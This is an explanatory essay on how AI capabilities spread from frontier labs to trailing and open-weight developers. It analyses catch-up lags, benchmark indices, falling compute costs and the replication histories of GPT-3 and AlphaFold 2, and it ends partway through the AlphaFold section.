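# How AI Capabilities Spread from Frontier Labs to Trailing and Open-Weight Developers

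## What "frontier labs would build it anyway" leaves out

The diffusion of AI capabilities is the spread of what the most advanced AI systems can do, or of the means to build them, from the developer that gets there first to everyone else. Frontier developers are the companies whose best models are at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trailing developers, which may be smaller companies, university groups, volunteer projects or state programmes, reach the same capability later. The lag is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and a given trailing developer reaching it.

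How long a follower lags depends partly on its own money and staff, and partly on what others release. Research papers, source code, training data and finished models are easy to copy, and a follower that starts from them has less to do. Anyone who publishes AI work can therefore affect when followers catch up, including people who don't want to build a frontier model.

Builders of epistemic AI (tools that help people find out what is true) often face this issue. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives forecasting systems, automated fact-checkers and aids to philosophical reasoning as examples, and argues that such tools could help people see the dangers of advanced AI in time to act. Much of the work it recommends produces things others can reuse: specialised datasets, benchmarks that grade performance on a task, and scaffolding, the software around a model that gives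 it tools and breaks its work into steps.

### The objection and the usual reply

Suppose a small group plans an AI forecasting tool, and a critic objects that the work will speed up AI. The group answers that the frontier labs can already do this or soon will, so its own contribution changes nothing.

In *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in September 2025, Qureshi considers the objection that work on AI decision-making tools adds to the knowledge, hype and investment behind AI in general. The objection also holds that better forecasting might make AI systems better at planning, which Qureshi considers a dangerous skill. Qureshi answers that any added hype is probably tiny compared with the billions of dollars already going into general AI, that builders can pick safer applications, and that the benefits might justify some speed-up.

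An older version of the exchange concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had argued that RLHF mattered little to AI progress at the time and that it was "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it". Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety, disputed this reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It replied that few researchers work at the cutting edge and that an idea obvious to one of them may not occur to the rest. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. By Conjecture's account, the technique took a few years to spread beyond a small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a language model, and the labs began training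 models to use it once it was public.

That example is suggestive, though Conjecture doesn't estimate how much sooner the labs would have moved if they had known. A commenter on the copy of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* posted to the discussion forum LessWrong asked what grounds there were for thinking that the delay had slowed progress "drastically". The same commenter usefully clarified that "others would do it anyway" is a claim that advancing capabilities does little harm, not an argument for doing it. The claim therefore depends on an estimate of how much harm it does.

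In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) distinguish applications that are peripheral to AI development from those that might feed back into it. Their example of the first kind is automated negotiation. It could shorten AI timelines by adding to hype and investment, or lengthen them by drawing talented people away from other AI work, and they expect the net effect to be very small. Automating research in one field might feed back into AI development, because the methods may help automate research in other fields. In that case, they count shorter timelines as a drawback, because the world would be better prepared if AI as a whole arrived later, but they accept that the benefit of having the application earlier may or may not outweigh this.

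In that comparison, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt write of "overall AI timelines" and do not distinguish an advance by a leading lab from one by a company a year behind it or by a military research institute. A release that brought ten followers up to the frontier without moving the frontier itself would not count as acceleration. Later in the appendices, they observe that if someone discourages certain developers from pursuing an innovation, others may step in, which bears on whether the work gets done but leaves open who ends up able to do it. The main article mentions the spread of powerful models as a problem that AI tools for information security might reduce, but does not discuss whether publishing the other tools might add to it.

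### Two dates

Let *F* be the date on which a frontier developer first has some capability, and *T* the date on which one particular follower has it. The lag is *T* − *F*. Now suppose that a release moves the follower's date from *T*₀, when it would have arrived without the release, to *T*₁. The release has shortened the lag by

(*T*₀ − *F*) − (*T*₁ − *F*) = *T*₀ − *T*₁.

This quantity is the catch-up acceleration, and *F* does not appear in it. The group replies that the frontier date, *F*, is in the past or close enough that a small project will not change it. Even if this is true, *T*₀ − *T*₁ could be anything from zero to the whole lag.

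The date a frontier lab gains a capability still matters indirectly, because the lab may then sell a product, publish a paper or lose staff to a rival, and each of these brings *T*₀ forward whatever the small group does. But a lab that keeps the capability quiet helps followers very little, so "they already have it" is then weak evidence about anyone else. "They soon will" is weaker still, because the small group may for a while be ahead of the frontier labs in its one narrow skill, and its release can reach leaders and followers at the same time.

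The LessWrong discussion also includes a way to estimate acceleration. Conjecture had drawn a curve on which a small early push led to a much earlier catastrophe, arguing that progress compounds. The commenter replied with the equation for exponential growth, d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, where *C* is the level of capability and *k* its growth rate. If a contribution multiplies *C* by some factor *m*, every later threshold arrives sooner by the same amount, (ln *m*)/*k*. Doubling capability, for example, saves one doubling time. Compounding therefore doesn't increase the time saved, which is simply how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. Another participant noted that the result could differ if growth were faster than exponential, but nobody in the exchange modelled that case.

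To apply the method to a follower, one asks how long that developer, rather than the rest of the field, would have taken, given its staff, its processors and whatever else was going to become public. Each follower has its own answer, so the same paper may save a well-funded company half a year and a hobbyist group nothing.

### What a release saves a follower

To reproduce a capability, a follower has to believe it is possible, find a method, turn the method into working software, gather data, train a model, and test and adapt it. Releases differ in how many of these steps they remove.

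A bare result, such as an announcement that a model has reached a certain score, saves followers the least work. They still learn from it that the goal is attainable, and it helps them raise money to pursue it. A paper also describes the method, so followers no longer have to search among approaches that fail. They still have to reimplement the capability, which means rebuilding it from the description without the original code or model. Code settles most of the small choices that papers leave out, but a team with only the paper can lose weeks finding out which of them matter.

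Data can save a developer more work than code can when good examples are scarce. A forecasting project might need many thousands of past questions, each with its outcome and the news available on the day it was asked. Forethought recommends benchmarks to builders because developers can aim at a metric, and sometimes train against it automatically, which speeds up work on the task it measures. Trailing developers can use the same benchmarks in the same way.

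Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A trained model is, for practical purposes, a file of weights with a modest amount of software to run it. Anyone who has the file can skip the search for a method, the data gathering and the training run, which is often the most expensive item because of the compute (processing power) it takes. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not the developer has also published the code and the data. The developer can't take the weights back once they have been downloaded. Users still need compute to run the model, but far less than the developer needed to train it.

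Paid access to a running model gives the customer none of this. The customer sends questions and receives answers, while the weights stay on the provider's machines, where the provider can watch for misuse and close accounts. For someone who only wants to use the capability, access can save as much work as the weights would, for as long as it lasts. A developer who wants to build the capability can use distillation, which means collecting a large number of answers from another, usually stronger, model and training its own model to imitate them. A company that publishes no paper, code or weights may therefore still shorten its followers' work by selling its product.

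An epistemic AI project may release several of these together. For example, a forecasting group might publish a paper, its scaffolding code and a question set, while paying for access to another company's model. Followers would then not have to develop the method, software or data themselves, but they would still need a model.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a frontier developer has a capability at month 0, and a follower working alone would need 12 months to match it. If a small group publishes a paper and code at month 0, the follower needs only 7 months. The release saves the follower 5 months without changing when the frontier developer reached the capability.

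Now suppose another team was going to publish the same material at month 2. Without the small group's release, the follower would have worked alone for two months, then used the other team's paper and code. About one month of its earlier work would still have been useful, so it would have needed 6 more months and been ready at month 8. In this case, the small group's release saves only 1 month.

Released weights change the calculation much more. If the follower needs about two weeks to install and test the model, the follower is ready at month 0.5.

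| What the group releases at month 0 | What others would have released | Follower ready without the group's release | Follower ready with it | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and code | Nothing | Month 12 | Month 7 | 5 |
| Paper and code | The same, at month 2 | Month 8 | Month 7 | 1 |
| Weights | Nothing | Month 12 | Month 0.5 | 11.5 |

The first two rows differ only in what a third party was going to do, which the small group will seldom know for certain. If the group thinks the other team is 50% likely to publish, the expected saving is 3 months, midway between 1 and 5. If it instead treats publication as certain because the idea seems obvious, it is using the row of the table most favorable to itself.

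Measuring each team's effect separately also understates their combined effect. The small group's publication at month 0 saves the follower only 1 month if the other team will publish at month 2 anyway, and the other team's publication then saves no further time. Each team can truthfully call its own effect small, but the follower would have needed 12 months instead of 7 if neither had published. Conjecture made the same complaint about alignment researchers in general, arguing that their separate accelerations add up if each of them reasons that others would do the work.

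### When the reply still succeeds

The reply can still succeed if followers lack the compute to use what the group releases, would have learned the same thing elsewhere at about the same time, or could do no harm with an earlier start. These are claims about followers, and the group has to argue for them separately from any claim about the frontier.

Lack of compute is the easiest of these barriers to overestimate. A developer that cannot afford a training run does gain little from a paper explaining how to do it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds a reason to expect compute to matter more over time. As AI systems take over research and development, whoever is willing to spend enough compute may be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. Publishing a method would then help followers less, because those with ample compute could rediscover it almost as fast as they could read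 about it, and the rest could not use it either way. But the same article describes compute as "more symmetrically available" than the editorial judgement and expertise that such tools need today, which suggests that more followers will be able to build them. Followers' lack of compute is also a weak argument for releasing weights, because the expensive training is already done. And a paper stays public, so a follower that buys processors next year can still use it.

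*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) treats whether followers would have learned the same thing elsewhere as a question of "counterfactual possession", meaning how far attackers and defenders would have obtained the knowledge without publication. The answer depends on how concentrated expertise and computation are within mainstream AI research, and on what the publication discloses. For state-run disinformation that uses AI-written text, the paper's test is whether the state employs researchers who could do the work independently. The later appendix omits this question about recipients. The answer can also favour release if defenders are the ones who would otherwise have lacked the knowledge.

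The remaining defence, that an earlier start would do no harm, is stronger for some tools than for others. Qureshi considers fact-checkers much safer to build than tools that draw on strategic planning or persuasion. Some advocates go further and want followers to catch up. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) favours quickly making strong epistemic capabilities widely available. That may well be right for a fact-checker. It is harder to judge for a forecasting system whose methods also improve planning, because much depends on who the follower is and how its rivals respond.

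The group cannot easily claim that a few months are too short to matter. Forethought's own case for building these tools is that small speed-ups can be decisive, because they may put a protective capability in place before the danger it protects against. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that an acceleration is worth having if it comes at a crucial time or lasts long enough to build on. A trailing developer's five months can meet either condition too. If they fall while defenders are still preparing for a dangerous capability, the defenders have that much less time to prepare.

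## How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Recent estimates for general capability range from about three to ten months. They differ mainly because researchers use different tests and different rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

### Counting backwards and forwards

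The usual method is to take the best open model on some scale, find the earliest closed model that scored at least as well, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap this way. This is the lag *T* − *F* from the previous section, with release dates used in place of the dates on which each developer first had the capability.

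For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 on an index maintained by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The first closed model to score at least that high was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out five months earlier, on 18 November 2025.

This gap is backward-looking. It is the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match, not the time open developers will need to match today's best closed model. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4 on the same index. In April, one could only forecast when an open model would reach that score. The forward-looking gap equals the backward-looking one if both sides improve at the same steady rate, and it is longer if the leaders have recently sped up.

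*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates both gaps. It puts Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the backward-looking measure. For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 expects one of the two fastest-improving Chinese developers to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 6.6 to 12.5 months after that model's limited release in April, most likely after almost nine months. These figures are rough because scaling01 had to calculate both models' index scores from partial results, and the forecast extends straight trend lines.

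The forward-looking gap matters more to someone deciding whether to publish today, because a new release can only help followers reach levels they haven't reached yet.

Release dates also leave out the time a developer has a model before releasing it. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, possibly in an earlier version, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before any customer did. Followers also test their models before release, but scaling01 guesses that US companies' lead is about a month longer than release dates show because their safety testing is more thorough.

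### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark works poorly for comparing models over several years. Each test separates models only for a while, because early models score close to zero on hard tests and later models score close to 100% on easy ones. Developers and testers also don't run every model on every test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with both problems by borrowing item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. As scaling01 explains, the method assigns each model one number for its capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty *D*, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope *a*, which determines how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is an S-shaped curve:

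score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 140 and slope 0.1, a model with capability 130 would score about 27%, a model at 140 would score 50%, and a model at 150 would score about 73%. Epoch's software starts from all the recorded scores and searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. It can therefore rate a model that hasn't been tested on every benchmark, and nobody has to set each benchmark's weight by hand.

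The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets them by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch estimates that the best available score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the index used. Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index published by the company Artificial Analysis. scaling01 regards the latter as a measure of everyday usefulness because agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of its weight. A month earlier, yaroslavvb had found that on the Artificial Analysis index another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months before. GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time,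 Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

scaling01 prefers the ECI for judging general capability, and the reasons are good ones. But the shorter lag may be the more useful figure for someone whose concern is routine programming. A follower can be almost level in one skill and half a year behind in another, and an average over many skills hides that.

### Epoch's estimates since 2024

In 2024 Epoch estimated that open models of any size trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months. GPT-4 accounts for some of the long lags in this early period. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and no open model matched it on the ECI until the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 about 14 months later.

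The gap then closed for a while. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Epoch AI reported an average lag of about three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Its calculation gave 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and an average gap of 7 index points.

For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The four-month figure lies well inside the earlier confidence interval, and Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, so the new figure does not show that open models have begun to fall further behind. The earlier method measured the time between the two curves at each capability level that both had reached. The new one takes the best open model available on each day and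 finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch repeatedly redraws its benchmark scores at random and recalculates the index to see how much the ratings depend on which scores are in the data. An open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it may count as level even when the closed model is probably somewhat better. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew from four months to six.

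The gap in points suggests a similar lag. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so an 8-point gap is almost seven months of progress. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate than four for how long open models take to equal a closed model, rather than to come close enough that the data can't separate them.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. To stay the same number of months behind, open developers and other followers must improve almost twice as fast too, and even then the gap in ECI points almost doubles.

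### Chinese developers and home computers

Epoch AI has also compared the best Chinese models with the best American ones, whether or not their weights are public. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap was never shorter than four months, and it reached 14 months in May 2024, when the first Chinese model passed GPT-4.

This average is longer than the three months for open models over almost the same period, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. Meta's Llama models help explain the difference, since they shortened the open–closed gap but, being American, didn't affect the gap between countries. Epoch's stricter rule for countries also helps explain it, because a Chinese model counted as equal only if it came within one index point of the American model.

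When Epoch made this comparison, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025. But in Epoch's May 2026 table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores just above o3, and Kimi K2.6 is four points ahead of it.

Public weights are of limited use to someone who can't run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and needs far more memory than a home computer has. Epoch AI therefore looked separately at models that fit on a single high-end gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. In August 2025 the best of these models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch based the estimate on four measures: two sets of exam questions, the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular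 benchmarks, which would make the lag in practical use somewhat longer.

### Benchmarks whose questions developers haven't seen

The same warning applies to large open models. Anyone can download a public benchmark's questions, so they may end up in a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score on them improves. Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month estimate is probably too low. Open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions are kept secret, and the leading companies don't release all of their best models, so the comparison leaves those models out.

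A 2026 analysis measured how far open models trailed closed ones on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. It set thresholds on most of them at intervals of five percentage points, then measured the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open model doing so. This produced about 110 measured lags. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and it has grown since.

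The analysts give a reason why the private figure may be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and instead use another company that hosts the same open weights and promises not to store what customers send. These hosts sometimes introduce hard-to-detect bugs that make a model perform slightly worse. Some of the "private" benchmarks were also not fully private, and the clearest leaks favoured closed models. OpenAI, for instance, had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems.

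These faults could explain some of the difference between the two figures, but probably not all of it. Many of the public scores have the opposite problem, because developers reported their own results. The analysts suspect that the gap on real work is larger still, because the big closed companies see more of how paying customers use their models and depend less on benchmark scores.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. They had still not matched OpenAI's o1 after 11 months, even though DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after the first version of o1. An average lag that counts only completed catch-ups excludes such cases until an open model catches up, so it can look short when followers are stuck.

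Further evidence came from narrower tests in autumn 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, reports that in September open models trailed by about seven months on questions about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. The test uses 60 photographs from three builds to examine visual and spatial reasoning, and the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Few developers have a reason to train for such a test, so tuning is less likely to have affected the result, though 60 photographs are a small sample. For cyber skills, Epoch AI found a gap of 6 to 7 months in October, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found 4 to 7 months in July, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. The May estimate is still the latest on Epoch's list for general capability.

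### Why a fixed level gets cheaper to reach

Followers would eventually reach any fixed level of capability, even if the leaders published nothing and nobody could query their models. Chips perform more calculations per dollar each year, and better algorithms and data reduce the number of calculations needed to train a model to the same level.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and that DeepSeek-V3, which came out 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many. DeepSeek-V3 still scores higher on the ECI, with 133 against GPT-4's 126.

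Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two consequences of falling compute requirements. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has. Leaders have the most compute, so they can use the same improvements to keep reaching new capabilities first. Old capabilities may therefore spread quickly even if the gap between leaders and followers stays the same.

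How long an unaided follower has to wait depends on two numbers. Suppose the leader used *R* times as much compute as the follower can afford, and that the compute needed for the same result falls by a factor of *r* each year. The follower can then afford the training run after

*t* = ln *R* / ln *r* years.

If the follower's budget also grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait shortens to ln *R* / (ln *r* + ln *g*). The table gives the wait for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes roughly this disadvantage for many Chinese and open-weight developers.

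| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait with a constant budget | Wait if the budget triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

Researchers disagree about which row is most accurate, with estimates of the yearly fall ranging from about threefold to about sixtyfold. They disagree partly about what to count. Training compute used to be a fair guide to the resources a capability required, but a reasoning model can make up for less training compute by using more compute each time someone runs it. A sharp fall in training compute may therefore overstate how much the required resources have fallen.

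Prices are easier to observe than training runs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collected what developers charge to run their models and found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Part of the fall comes from economic forces such as competition between sellers. The data confirm that old capabilities quickly become cheap to use, but they can't settle the dispute about training because they don't measure its cost.

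How much releases help followers depends on how fast compute requirements fall, which is disputed. Measured lags run from about 3 to 10 months. If compute requirements fall only threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a constant budget would need 25 months to match the leader's model on its own, so something else must have shortened its lag by more than a year. If they fall sixtyfold a year, the same follower could do so in 7 months without help.

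But any estimate of how fast compute requirements fall, if it is based on real models, already includes the help their developers had. A company that builds on published methods or trains on a rival's outputs needs less compute than it would alone, and that saving is counted in the general trend. A steep fall in compute requirements is therefore poor evidence that followers would have reached the same capabilities without frontier labs' releases.

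### Why a lag doesn't reveal its causes

A measured lag reflects when the follower reached a capability, but the catch-up acceleration also depends on when the follower would have reached it without the release. Kimi K2.6's measured lag of five months would be the same whether Moonshot would have needed six months or twenty without other developers' papers, models and outputs.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a developer with little compute can keep up: find better methods itself, copy the leaders' methods, or distil their models. Most followers probably do some of each, and the lag measures only their combined effect. According to the essay, copying methods probably does little to offset a tenfold compute disadvantage, partly because a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model, and the leaders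 would move on in that time. Distillation could help more, according to the essay, but it describes the evidence as patchy.

Copying also goes in both directions, because the leading companies read their followers' papers and study their open models. A release can therefore speed up everyone and leave the lag unchanged. Suppose that, without the release, a leader would reach some new capability in month 13 and a follower in month 18. If the release moves these dates up to months 10 and 15, the follower gains three months, but the lag is still five months. A steady lag over several years is therefore consistent with releases helping followers a great deal or hardly at all.

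Sometimes the lag changes because a company changes its release policy. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but it offered Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, only as a service. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on the ECI, more than any open model in Epoch AI's May table. The first closed model to score at least that high was Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the best open model would have been two months behind, with no difference in Meta's technical ability. Kimi K2.6, which became the best open model later in April, was five months behind.

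An average lag also describes only the fastest follower at each moment. The second-fastest may be a few months further back, and a university group several years. A release that doesn't help Moonshot may still save the university group most of its work. Estimating how much work a release saves requires cases where the dates of both the original and the copy are recorded, along with what the copying team had to work from.

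## GPT-3 and AlphaFold: two capabilities rebuilt from published work

Good records exist of how other teams rebuilt the capabilities of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's series of models that predict the shapes of proteins. In both cases the developer at first described its method without releasing the trained model, and the other teams worked from that description. Almost two years passed before outsiders could get the weights of a model roughly equal to GPT-3. A university laboratory came close to matching AlphaFold 2 in about seven months, before DeepMind had published a full account of it.

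### From GPT-3 to OPT-175B

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it only to predict how a text continues. OpenAI's May 2020 paper showed that the model could do many other tasks when given a few examples. The paper also gave other developers reason to think they could get much better models largely by spending more on compute. OpenAI disclosed the architecture and the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how far the weights move at each step. It kept the weights and the training code private, and outsiders could use the model only through OpenAI's service.

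Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies by Ben Cottier, reconstructs what happened next. Cottier did most of the research between April and August 2022. He examined nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. Many of his figures are best guesses, and the ranges given with them below are his 90% confidence intervals.

| Date | Event | What outsiders could get |
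|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Nvidia publishes Megatron-LM, software for training large language models | Code |
| October 2019 | OpenAI probably finishes training GPT-3 | Nothing |
| May 2020 | OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper | Method and hyperparameters, and later access to the running model |
| December 2020 | DeepMind finishes Gopher, a better model | Nothing until a paper in December 2021 |
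| February 2022 | The volunteer group EleutherAI releases GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion weights | Weights, code and training data |
| May 2022 | Meta announces OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3 | Code for everyone, weights for approved researchers |
| July 2022 | BigScience, an international research project, releases BLOOM, a model of similar size | Weights for everyone |

Cottier counts 7 months from GPT-3's publication to a better model, DeepMind's Gopher, and 23 months to an equally good model that outsiders could obtain, Meta's OPT-175B. The first count ends when DeepMind finished Gopher, a year before the public heard of it, but the second ends when Meta announced OPT-175B, about four months after training finished. OpenAI finished GPT-3 in October 2019, and measured from then, DeepMind took about 14 months to finish its model and Meta took about 27.

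Cottier distinguishes several ways the capability spread. In open publication, the developer makes the model available or allows someone else to. In replication, another team trains a model with the same architecture from scratch and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks. In incremental research, a team makes a fairly small change to an existing method and produces something comparable or better. Cottier also looked for multiple discovery, in which two developers have the same idea independently, but doubts that it played much part.

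Until May 2022, developers obtained models like GPT-3 through incremental research. Companies in the United States, Britain, Israel, South Korea and China built nine of them, but none made the weights widely accessible, so university researchers were no closer to having them than in 2020. OPT-175B was released that May, and Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get its weights, far more people than had built such a model.

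It is doubtful that OPT-175B equalled GPT-3. It scored about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, which just met the threshold for replication. But practitioners told Cottier that it was much worse in use, and he then wrote that he would probably no longer call it a successful replication. In November 2022, 30 months after the GPT-3 paper, he was 90% confident that no model that anyone could immediately download for free was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The 23 months are therefore better treated as a minimum.

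### What held the followers back

Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and processors to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. His best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought their work forward by six months, with a range of 1 to 18. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told him that the company had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Seeing GPT-3's results probably helped such well-equipped developers more than the details in the paper did.

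Other developers lacked compute more than anything else. Cottier estimates that a typical project to build a GPT-3-like model spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (3 to 81 times), and 31 times the cost of collecting GPT-3's raw text (7 to 97 times). He estimates that the compute for the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. Including experiments and failed attempts, his totals are $49 million and $6 million.

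The cost of the final training run fell sevenfold in two years, and much of the fall came from better chips. Meta trained on Nvidia's A100, which is up to six times as efficient as the V100 OpenAI had used. Cottier also credits published methods and open-source software with making the engineering easier.

The next obstacle was a shortage of skilled staff. Training a model across hundreds of chips involves frequent failures, and few people had experience fixing them. Cottier thinks money and skill can partly substitute for each other. With a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the best three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3, because the budget left almost no room for mistakes. With about $10 million, four people might have managed it if they had a combined two years of experience training models with at least a billion weights.

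EleutherAI's experience shows how hard it is to separate the two obstacles. The group set out to replicate GPT-3 and began work on its GPT-NeoX software in December 2020. It first used chips that Google lends to researchers, but these weren't enough. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, then gave it free use of more powerful chips in return for learning what customers would need to train large models. EleutherAI ended up with a model with about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3. Sid Black, a main contributor, said that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips, though he later put the chance at only 40–50%. The model's size is therefore weak evidence of the limits of EleutherAI's skill.

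Cottier also estimated how much particular releases saved these teams, or would have saved them.

| Material | Did OpenAI publish it? | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's hyperparameters | Yes | Saves a replicator 8% of its total compute cost (1% to 20%) |
| Code for training GPT-3 | No | Would have saved EleutherAI two months (1 to 6) and Meta two weeks (1 to 6) |
| A large enough dataset, with code to process raw text | No | Would have saved EleutherAI four weeks (1 to 10) |

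These savings are small compared with the 23 months. EleutherAI might have finished its 14-month project about three months sooner with both code and data. Meta needed only 78 days to prepare and train OPT-175B, including 33 for the training run, so most of the wait came before its project began. Published code would have shortened that part of the wait only if it had led Meta to start earlier. The estimates also cover only teams that finished a model, and code may matter more to a team that would otherwise never start.

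Some of the most useful help came from parties other than OpenAI. Meta, EleutherAI, BigScience and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all built on Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Working without funding, EleutherAI's volunteers compiled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of software, datasets, smaller models and published details makes it easier to rebuild a model that its developer never released. He ranks such open tools third among the factors that sped developers up, after publicity about what GPT-3 could do and gifts of compute. BigScience, for example, trained BLOOM with a €3 million grant of time on a French public supercomputer.

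### Delaying publication

OpenAI and DeepMind also slowed their followers by publishing late. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months sooner, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months sooner. Both companies apparently waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Cottier believes the delays slowed diffusion significantly, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

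The effect must have differed between followers. If Google mainly needed convincing that larger models were worth building, a paper that came four months late could have delayed it by most of that time, unless its staff had already heard rumours. A group that couldn't yet afford the compute would have been delayed less.

Delaying publication also stops working once somebody else publishes the same idea. Cottier guesses that, without the papers on GPT-3 and on how performance improves with scale, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries about six months later (range 1 to 18 months). If so, nobody else was likely to publish first during OpenAI's four-month delay, and waiting two years might have achieved little more than waiting six months. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had held the paper back partly out of concern about advanced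 AI, but that a delay of months "doesn't really count". The same person described the wait as tense because a rival might publish first.

### AlphaFold 2: an outline was almost enough

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in the laboratory can take years. Every two years, researchers test their methods for predicting these shapes in a blind contest called CASP, in which they receive the sequences of proteins whose measured shapes aren't yet public. At the end of November 2020, AlphaFold 2 won CASP14 by a wide margin.

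DeepMind outlined the method at the conference but published neither a paper nor code. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, list five ideas that they took from the presentation:

- The network starts from the full sequences of related proteins, lined up side by side, instead of statistics calculated from them. Amino acids that change together over evolution are probably close together in the folded protein.
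- It uses attention, a mechanism that relates any two positions in the chain directly, however far apart they are.
- It processes the sequence and a map of distances between amino acids in two parallel tracks, which repeatedly exchange information.
- A further part of the network adjusts the positions of the atoms themselves, in a way that doesn't depend on how the protein is turned in space.
- Training runs from end to end, so errors in the final structure correct every earlier part of the network.

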